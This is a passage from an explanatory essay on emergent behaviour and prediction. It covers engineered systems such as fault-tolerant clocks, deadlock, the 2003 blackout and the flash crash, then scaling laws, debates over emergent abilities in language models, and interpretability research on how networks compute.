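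Parts often rely on one another, but an argument from their guarantees isn't circular if each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. In Macy and Evtushenko's crowd of people with a threshold of 1, each person stays calm at the next moment if everyone else has been calm so far. If everyone is calm at the start, they therefore stay calm for ever. Engineers can't use the same argument to prove that something will eventually happen. For example, each person in the crowd would riot if somebody else did, but it doesn't follow that anyone will.

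According to Rushby, engineers know how to compose properties this way on a small scale, but large systems contain too much that the proofs leave out.

### Clocks that tolerate a faulty clock

Engineers can also guarantee properties that are emergent under the "new kind" test, such as the agreed time in the clock network that Kopetz and colleagues describe. This time stays correct when a clock fails, but tolerating *k* faulty clocks takes at least 3*k* + 1 clocks in total.

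Suppose each computer collects all the readings, ignores the highest and the lowest, and sets its clock to the average of the rest. Three working clocks, A, B and C, are 0, 4 and 8 milliseconds fast. A faulty fourth clock sends each of them a different reading.

| Clock | Own reading | Reading from the faulty clock | Readings kept | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | 0 and 4 | 2 |
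| B | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 100 | 4 and 8 | 6 |

The gap between the working clocks shrinks from 8 milliseconds to 4. Each correction at least halves the gap, whatever the faulty clock sends. If the clocks drift apart by at most 1 millisecond between corrections, the gap just before each correction falls towards 2 milliseconds or less.

The method fails with three clocks. Suppose the two working clocks are 0 and 8 milliseconds fast, and the faulty clock sends −8 to the first computer and 16 to the second. The first computer keeps the middle of −8, 0 and 8, which is 0, and the second keeps the middle of 0, 8 and 16, which is 8. Neither computer adjusts its clock, and the same thing can happen at every correction.

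A designer can use the drift of each clock and the correction rule to guarantee the accuracy of a four-clock network before anyone builds it. The guarantee holds only if no more than one clock is faulty. A manufacturing flaw shared by two clocks would break that assumption.

### A deadlock in a booking system

Kopetz and colleagues also describe a seat reservation system with two types of process. Type A deals with the money and then the seat, while type B starts with the seat. Each task has a lock that only one process can hold at a time. The system runs indefinitely with processes of either type alone, but a mixture can stop it for good:

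1. A type A process takes the money lock.
2. Before it can take the seat lock, a type B process takes that one.
3. The type A process now waits for the seat lock and the type B process for the money lock. Neither releases the lock it already holds.

Kopetz and colleagues call this deadlock fully explainable but "not predictable, even in theory". When two processes request the same lock at the same instant, the circuit can hover between two states before it settles, and nobody can predict which process will get the lock. If a type A process and a type B process request the seat lock simultaneously, both can finish when A gets it, but both stop when B does.

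That argument is about when a deadlock will happen, but an engineer can work out from the design whether one can happen at all. Each process holds no locks, one lock or both, which gives nine combinations for a pair. Three of these are impossible because both processes would hold the same lock. The system can reach the other six, including one in which each process holds one lock and waits forever for the other's.

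Engineers can also prevent deadlock at the design stage by numbering the locks and making every process take them in numerical order. A deadlock would need a ring of processes, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds. Under this rule, each process waits only for a lock with a higher number than any it holds, so the numbers would have to keep rising round the ring and back to the start, which is impossible. The proof covers any number of processes, so engineers don't have to search a state space that grows with each added process.

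A designer can also estimate how often deadlock will happen. Suppose one process of each type starts at a random moment in every second, and each holds its first lock for a millisecond before requesting the other. Deadlock occurs if the two start within a millisecond of each other, which happens about once every 500 seconds. The system would probably deadlock within a quarter of an hour, but a one-minute test would probably miss the fault.

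### Networks that collapse under repeated messages

Networks can collapse even when every component works as designed. In many networks, a sender that receives no acknowledgement within a set time sends the message again. This helps if the message was lost, but if it was only delayed, the extra copy adds traffic and makes delays worse.

A channel that can carry 100 messages a second easily handles 60 new ones a second. But if a burst of traffic delays the acknowledgements and every sender starts sending each message twice, the load rises to 120 a second and the queue keeps growing even after the burst ends. Kopetz and colleagues call this thrashing. They describe how it can happen in an industrial plant when a serious fault sets off many alarms at once, so the alarm network is most likely to fail when operators most need it.

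Anyone who knows a channel's capacity, the message rate and the time limit can predict whether messages will arrive too late under heavy load, but a test under normal load would not reveal the problem. The Internet is harder to protect because its owners are independent. Maier wrote in 1998 that its method of control relied on "good intentions", so computers that broke the rules, by accident or on purpose, could disrupt it. Engineers already knew how to make networks withstand such computers, but had not built these methods into them.

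### Interactions that nobody modelled

The proof about the radar and the command computer fails if someone connects another radar to the same computer. Each radar still sends no more than ten reports a second, but the computer now receives up to twenty. Rushby describes a general pattern in which engineers prove one property of A and B together and another of A and C together, but overlook that C can affect how A and B interact. The three together then lack a property that A and B had, although each part behaves correctly.

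Kopetz and colleagues use the term "hidden channel" for a flow of information that the sender is unaware of and the designers left out of their models. Such channels often run through the physical surroundings. For instance, the processor on a smart card gives off electromagnetic signals that attackers can use to break its security.

Components can also affect each other physically in ways their designers didn't plan, and Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. In 2000 a tyre burst during take-off from Paris, and the debris ruptured a tank. Strict partitioning can stop one program from writing into another's memory or taking over the processor, but it can't prevent physical interactions like this one.

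Rushby says the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines because interactions between parts can be overlooked. The maker of a braking computer can prove that the computer meets its specification, but can't know what will be installed next to it or what else will draw on its power supply. Examining the whole aircraft gives the regulator a chance to consider such interactions, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of them, since Concorde was a certified aircraft. In a system of systems, the owners of the parts can also change them after approval.

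### The 2003 blackout

The North American power grid belongs to nearly 3,500 organisations. On 14 August 2003 it failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). The failure began in the Ohio network of a company called FirstEnergy.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, explains how one fault can lead to others. Electricity flows along every available path, so when a line fails, the others immediately carry more. The extra current heats them, and they expand and sag. A line that sags too close to a tree can short-circuit and switch off, which adds to the load on the rest. FirstEnergy lost three major lines and a smaller one because it had not kept the trees beneath them short enough.

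At 3:05 that afternoon, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults, including the loss of the first major line to fail. Checking combinations is much harder, because 800 faults make about 320,000 pairs and 85 million groups of three. The industry's rules instead required operators to readjust the grid within 30 minutes of each loss so that it could survive the next. The grid's safety therefore depended on operators noticing every loss and responding. But FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, and the company had no backup and no procedure to ensure operators knew whether their tools were working. The regional coordinator, MISO, was using out-of-date data and did not detect the problem in time to help.

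Engineers could have known much of this in advance. The Task Force found clear evidence that the area around Cleveland and Akron was highly vulnerable to unstable voltage, but FirstEnergy had not done the studies needed to understand the danger. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, concluded that every cause it identified had existed before the blackout and was preventable.

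That supports Rushby, although investigators who know which lines failed have an easier task than planners. Even so, the investigators did not list FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its voltage problems among the causes in their interim report, published three months after the blackout. They identified it only through later analysis.

Adcock and colleagues cite the blackout as an example of strong emergence, by which they mean unexpected behaviour, and write that there was no equipment failure. This claim is hard to reconcile with the failed alarms and short-circuited lines. The Task Force mostly blamed the organisations responsible for the equipment, and a model of the wires alone would not have included their mistakes.

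### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the official findings by staff of the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. They describe a loop in the market for E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index:

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
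2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first batch. They then sold contracts to avoid holding too many.
3. As other buyers became scarce, these traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. The program responded to rising volume by selling faster.

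If traders pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, the volume is 10,000, so the program sells another 900 even though nobody new wants to buy. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

Automatic pauses did not work as well for individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, which protected each firm. But when many stopped together, buyers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchange's pause had stopped buying and selling at the same time, whereas each firm's pause removed only that firm's offers.

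Economists already knew that such a crash was possible. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the market's intermediaries and causes a crash without any bad news. The intermediaries in the E-Mini market together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days the study covered, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The exchange had installed its safeguard before the crash, and the SEC had invited comments on high-frequency trading in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* in January 2010. But according to The Trade's *SEC to use 6 May slump to push reforms*, no universal safeguard covered unusual trading in individual shares. The SEC told Congress that exchanges proposed one soon after the crash, which would pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if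 its price moved by more than 10 percent in five minutes.

Experience would have been a poor guide to the 2010 sale, which took 20 minutes in total. The same fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, because the fund's traders combined manual orders with programs that factored in price and time.

Investigators still disagree about what caused the crash. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, less than half of the net sales by investors of its kind. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so the program may have interacted with their normal behaviour in abnormal conditions. Kopetz and colleagues consider the crash unexplained in practice, because nobody has a complete record of the order of events and analysts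 lack access to the firms' algorithms. The hindsight on which Hybertson relies may therefore also be inadequate when the owners of the parts withhold information.

### Simulating the whole before it exists

Armed forces can't test every configuration of a large weapons network, because of the cost and the conditions required. In *Identifying and quantifying emergent behavior through system of systems modeling and simulation*, Cummings (2015) argues that simulating components one at a time cannot reveal emergent behaviour. Her framework simulates them together, lets analysts swap one component for another and measures the whole system.

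Simulation has exposed weaknesses in a model of ballistic missile defence. Attackers fired missiles at random and won if at least one hit its target. No strategy let the defenders win every time, and the attackers had at least one strategy that always succeeded. Planners would want to know this before buying more interceptors, though a real network might lack these weaknesses or have others.

Simulations, like proofs, cover only the interactions in the model, and this includes the 2025 rescue boat study by Haugen and colleagues. For example, a simulation of FirstEnergy's power lines that assumed the alarms worked would have shown operators responding in time.

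### Using hindsight to build foresight

Rushby's diagnosis is hard to refute, because after any failure somebody can name a fact that the designers did not know. The diagnosis helps with prediction only if engineers can find the gaps in their knowledge beforehand. Rushby describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to grade ignorance about each part of a design as low, medium or high, and to replace a part if the combined grade is too high. Black and Koopman suggest dividing a safety goal such as "no collision" into separate goals for the brakes, the steering and so on, plus an unknown remainder that designers try to minimize. Rushby thinks they underestimate how much the separate goals interact.

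Hybertson wants engineers to record what worked and what failed in systems already in use, so that later designers can recognise the same patterns. Deadlock suggests that such lessons apply more widely than he allows. Programmers first learned about it from systems that stopped, but the proof that taking locks in a fixed order prevents deadlock applies to any system that uses locks, including types that nobody has built. Engineers who know from past failures to look for deadlock can now check for it in the design.

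That still leaves the questions nobody has thought to ask. Rushby concludes that widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable" when engineers build systems from other systems that they don't fully understand. He suggests limiting the damage by partitioning components and monitoring the assumptions on which proofs depend. The exchange's five-second pause worked similarly, reacting to extreme price moves without anyone having to foresee their cause. A monitor that counted the reports reaching the command computer would also detect the overload from an extra radar, even if nobody had told the computer's owner about the radar.

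## Forecasting a large AI model's abilities from its training recipe

Engineers can tell from a radar's design what it will do, but the designers of a neural network do not specify its parts in this way. They choose a recipe, which is their equivalent of component design and consists of the architecture, the training data and the amount of computing power. Training then sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. No single weight does anything useful alone, so one network is not a system of systems. It is still a good test of prediction, because designers want to know what an expensive model will be able to do before they pay for it.

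Marin's *About Delphi* gives the training recipe for the largest model in Delphi, a set of language models that the Marin team built for research on scaling. Training adjusted the model's 25 billion weights to make it better at guessing the next token (a word or part of a word). It used 628 billion tokens and about 10²³ arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The trained model can solve about a quarter of the problems in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

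### What a scaling law predicts

A model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token. Each token in a large body of text contributes −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and the loss is the average of these contributions. A loss of 2.2, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−2.2), or about 0.11.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the quantities in the recipe. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form. With *N* for the number of weights and *D* for the number of training tokens, it is

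loss = *c* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β.

The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If α were 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the second term. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, or 9.4 × 10²² for the largest Delphi model. A designer with a fixed budget can therefore use the formula to choose between a bigger model and more text.

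Researchers train a range of small models, fit the formula's constants to the results and extrapolate to larger models. Nobody derives the constants from the architecture, so the forecast is based on smaller complete systems rather than on the design of the parts. It can be very accurate. Marin registered a forecast of the largest Delphi model's final loss in advance, using 1/300 of the computing power the model needed, and was right to within 0.2 percent. *Skaling* (2026) used a variant of the formula to extrapolate from low-compute training runs to 112 high-compute ones, with an average error of 0.60 percent. The usual form's error was 3.9 times as large.

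This accuracy depends on how carefully researchers train the small models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that designers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data, so developers trained early language models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the conflict to details such as how to count weights and how to tune training settings. Lourie and colleagues tried up to 256 combinations of settings at each model size. They saw no scaling law with only four combinations and needed all 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so researchers who try too few combinations may miss a scaling law that exists.

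### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A designer who knows the loss still doesn't know what the model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

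Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent. Their definition compares a large model with smaller models, not a whole with its parts. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, which leaves open other methods of prediction. They also noted that better data might make an ability appear in a smaller model, and did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold.

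A lack of improvement as models grow can mislead forecasters about what a still larger model will do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested changing them. PaLM, a later model without such major changes, did better than chance once it had 540 billion weights.

### All-or-nothing scoring

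In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates the jumps. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is right. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves a proportion *p*¹⁰ of the problems.

| Accuracy on each step | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
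|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten steps | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on a ten-step problem rises from 0.11 to 0.60. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step solves about one such problem in a thousand, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

If this explanation is right, the jumps should disappear when researchers give partial credit or use larger tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they scored each answer by how far it was from the correct string of digits. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.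 They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similar rule.

The experiments cast doubt on whether a network's ability to add numbers appears suddenly. That ability is still an emergent property of the network, however gradually it improves, because no single weight can add two numbers. The experiments therefore do not support Schaeffer's broader claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

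### What the scoring does not explain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the reply did not fully rule out emergence. One weakness of the reply is its assumption that steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the problems and has a per-step accuracy of 0.60 on the rest. Its average per-step accuracy is 0.80, as in the table, but it solves just over 50 percent of the problems instead of 11 percent. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors are distributed across problems as well as how many there are.

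Wei and colleagues had already called all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps, because they also occurred in multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of these tests with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so lower is better, and the jumps disappeared. But the Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a question with four options, a model that picks an answer at random and gives it a probability of 100 percent scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, although both are only guessing.

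*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option. On MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exams, this continuous measure still rose only after the loss fell below a threshold. So the scoring method explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all.

Even where the underlying improvement is smooth, a forecaster has to use it to predict whether whole answers will be correct, because a user who needs a correct total gains little from a sum with nine of its ten digits right. Wei and colleagues found that small models' probabilities for the right answers were improving on six tests while their scores stayed near chance, but could not tell from this when the scores would rise.

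### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

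A designer who knows such a threshold can use a scaling law to work out which recipes will cross it. But Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it, so this method cannot predict an ability before a model has shown it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find the threshold using only models that had not reached it:

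1. They took copies of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at various points in its training, when it was still scoring near chance on a test.
2. They fine-tuned each copy, which means training it further, on examples of the task. The fine-tuned copies began to succeed at a higher loss than ordinary models would.
3. They repeated this with less and less fine-tuning data, and the threshold moved down towards its ordinary value.
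4. They fitted a curve to these thresholds and extended it to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

If *D* is now the number of fine-tuning examples, their curve is

threshold = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

with *k*, α and *C* fitted to the results. They then compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold. Leaving out the best small models showed how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues could use models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

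These margins leave little time to prepare for a dangerous ability. Larger models had already acquired all four abilities, so the experiment couldn't show how often the method would forecast an ability that never arrives. The LLaMA 2 models, which had up to 70 billion weights, solved fewer than 0.2 percent of the problems in a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues forecast that a larger model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this forecast.

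### How often scores follow a smooth trend

Sudden jumps are only one way a forecast can fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results on 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or jumped.

The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. When the loss was measured on one body of text, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster on a question-answering test than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the loss was measured on a different text. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments and followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity may therefore come from the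 measurements. The figure of 39 percent describes one collection of tests and models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho expected that better methods might improve on it.

Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means equal ability also depends on using the same training data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, which had different recipes. Ranking the models by loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement) with their ranking on difficult tests. Patel and colleagues then had the models read expert solutions and measured, for example, how often the expert's next token was among a model's top guesses. Combining several such measures raised the correlation to 0.81. However, a designer needs a trained model, not just its recipe, to take these measurements.

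### The newest forecasts

Recent methods predict well once small models have begun to succeed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted test scores directly from computing power. The average error was below 3 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power than any used in the fit, but the fit left out every model that scored less than 5 points above chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network to make the forecasts and reached an average error of 1.99 percent on 66 tests. Its forecasts identified the better of two recipes only 76.6 percent of the time, since two recipes may differ by less than the error.

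The harder case is a test on which every small model scores near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made such tests easier by giving the models hints. One kind of hint reveals part of a worked solution. Another lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token. In its simplest form, their law is

score = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

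where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *C* is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power and *H* is the amount of help. The fitted constants β₁ and β₂ give an exchange rate between the two. If β₂ were twice β₁, a hint level of 0.5 would raise the score as much as ten times more computing power. The forecaster fits the law to small models with hints, then sets *H* to zero and *C* to the value for the large model.

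Van Adrichem and colleagues used the scores, with hints, of Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 percent, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low. The method also worked on released models from the Qwen and Gemma families. In one comparison, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen models predicted a score of almost 100 percent on a mathematics competition for a larger model that scored 12 percent, because nearly any curve will pass through two points near zero. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Over all the families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

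These tests used models that already existed, unlike Marin's registered forecast of the loss. Only Delphi used one recipe at every size, and its largest model was trained with about a twenty-fifth of the computing power used for PaLM in 2022. The main comparison also left out cases in which no model in the family scored above zero, so, like Snell and colleagues' experiment, it provides little evidence about false alarms.

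### One recipe, different abilities

Averaging over repeated training runs also made these forecasts more accurate, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one Delphi model at each level of computing power instead of averaging up to three, the mean error of their GSM8K forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

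*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined this variation in Pythia models, which come in several sizes, with each size trained several times from different random starting weights. Some of the smallest models learned to continue a simple repeated pattern, and others never did. At two larger sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models of each size learned the task, but at different points in training. For a small model, the recipe may therefore give only the odds of an ability, much as Fontanari's formula gives the odds of a riot.

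Monitoring a model during training can help forecast an ability when the training recipe can't. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and timed the formation of an internal component known to precede a certain pattern-copying ability. The timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability, typically with about 15 percent of training still to go before it appeared. In an artificial language designed to mislead the method, the component formed in all ten runs that could not gain the ability, so Howe needed a stricter rule to avoid false alarms. The method works only for abilities with a known precursor.

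AI models have not proved to be better forecasters. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models predicted how the score curves of individual runs would continue. Overall, none did better than assuming the score would stay at its last value. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the run's configuration instead of the curve, its error was 21 percent higher.

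### Abilities without a test

A designer can thus forecast a model's average error closely from smaller models built to the same recipe, and its scores on some tests to within a few points. But all of these methods require someone to choose a measurement first. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that even a clearly defined milestone may lack the comparable public records that a forecast needs. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that nobody is likely to know every task a language model can do from a prompt, since its training does not explicitly include them. Hints made it possible to forecast a GSM8K score at a thousand times the computing power, but only because people had already written the problems and their solutions.

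## Explaining an AI model's behaviour from its internal parts

A scaling law forecasts a language model's average error without describing how the model works. Researchers studying how it works have an advantage over engineers studying a system of systems, where the owners of the parts may keep their designs secret. A researcher with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and record every number the network calculates. It is difficult to turn those numbers into the kind of explanation Yudkowsky demanded, a specific model whose parts a person can alter to see what follows. Researchers have done this thoroughly for one small network and partially for large ones.

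### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to do addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The 113 numbers run from 0 to 112, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

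Nobody told the network how to add. By studying its weights, Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned a method based on trigonometry:

1. Turn each number into a position on a circle. For a given frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine the two positions, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for sines. This gives the position of *a* + *b*, and the circle takes care of the wrapping.
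3. Score every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The correct answer scores exactly 1.
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies. With only one, a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one. For 50 + 80, the wrong answer 25 scores almost as high as the correct answer 17 at frequency 14, but the other frequencies separate them. The table weights all five frequencies equally, while the network weights them only roughly equally.

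| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Score for 25 (wrong) | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. It did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies from its output, and its loss fell by 70 percent when they kept only those frequencies. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons, the units that do much of the calculating, with simple formulas. The loss rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy did not change.

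This is an explanation by Yudkowsky's standard, because someone who understands the algorithm can predict which changes will ruin the network's addition. It also partly answers the commenter who defended *Artificial Addition* by saying that people could build a network that adds and still be confused about addition. The researchers worked out how the network adds, but only after training it and with a lot of manual work.

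The researchers could not have worked out the method from the task alone. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that later researchers found that transformers solve such sums with one of two algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza".

### Gradual progress behind a sudden jump

The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

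Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present at each stage of training. Their restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Their excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The two measures revealed three phases:

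| Phase | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training sums and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, but loss on unseen sums stays flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The network sheds the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumps |

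Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller. This favours the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the trigonometric method.

The loss on unseen sums is already a fine-grained score, and it too changed suddenly, so finer scoring would not have removed the jump here as it did in the cases Schaeffer and colleagues studied. Only measurements taken inside the network showed the gradual progress.

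But these measurements would have been little use for forecasting. Both depend on frequencies the researchers found in the finished network, so someone watching the first run would not have known what to track. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge they cannot predict when such a jump will happen. Howe's later forecasts of a pattern-copying ability were possible because researchers already knew which component forms first.

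### Tracing circuits in a large model

Large language models are harder to take apart, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic dealt with this by building a more readable stand-in for the model. Its units, called features, are active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The method has four steps:

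1. Train the features to reproduce the output of the model's neurons.
2. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer.
3. Discard the least important features and links, and group features with similar meanings.
4. Suppress or boost some of the features in the original model and check that the answer changes as expected.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In about half the poems they examined, features for a possible rhyme,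 such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line that would end with it.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement, that the method gave them "satisfying insight" into roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample.

The stand-in is also an imperfect copy. The best stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that force the two to match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which control which earlier words affect each later one, so a trace can show what information moved but not why. Even a simplified trace often contains hundreds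 of features and tens of thousands of links.

Each trace explains one answer to one prompt. The California experiment suggests that the Dallas explanation applies to other states, but a forecaster can't use it to predict how the model would handle a different kind of request, such as one for medical advice.

### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell on what counts as emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that neither a sudden jump in test scores nor a surprising skill is enough to show emergence. In their view, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics, for example. To support a claim that an ability emerged in a network, researchers should therefore identify a few internal variables that predict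 the behaviour without using the individual weights. This requirement is close to Carroll and Parola's test but has to be applied inside the network.

Krakauer and colleagues' argument depends on where a system's structure comes from. A quartz crystal produces electricity under pressure because of simple interactions among its atoms, and nobody selected the atoms for that purpose. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight of a language model to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so the model might perform well by having a separate mechanism for each regularity in the text, without any simpler internal description. A sudden improvement in performance is not enough to show emergence, since an ordinary program can also improve suddenly when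 its programmer adds the last loop.

Krakauer and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence of emergence, including compressed internal representations and skills that carry over to new tasks. One promising case is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal Othello moves. It formed an internal representation of the board. They consider the case unproven because another study described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

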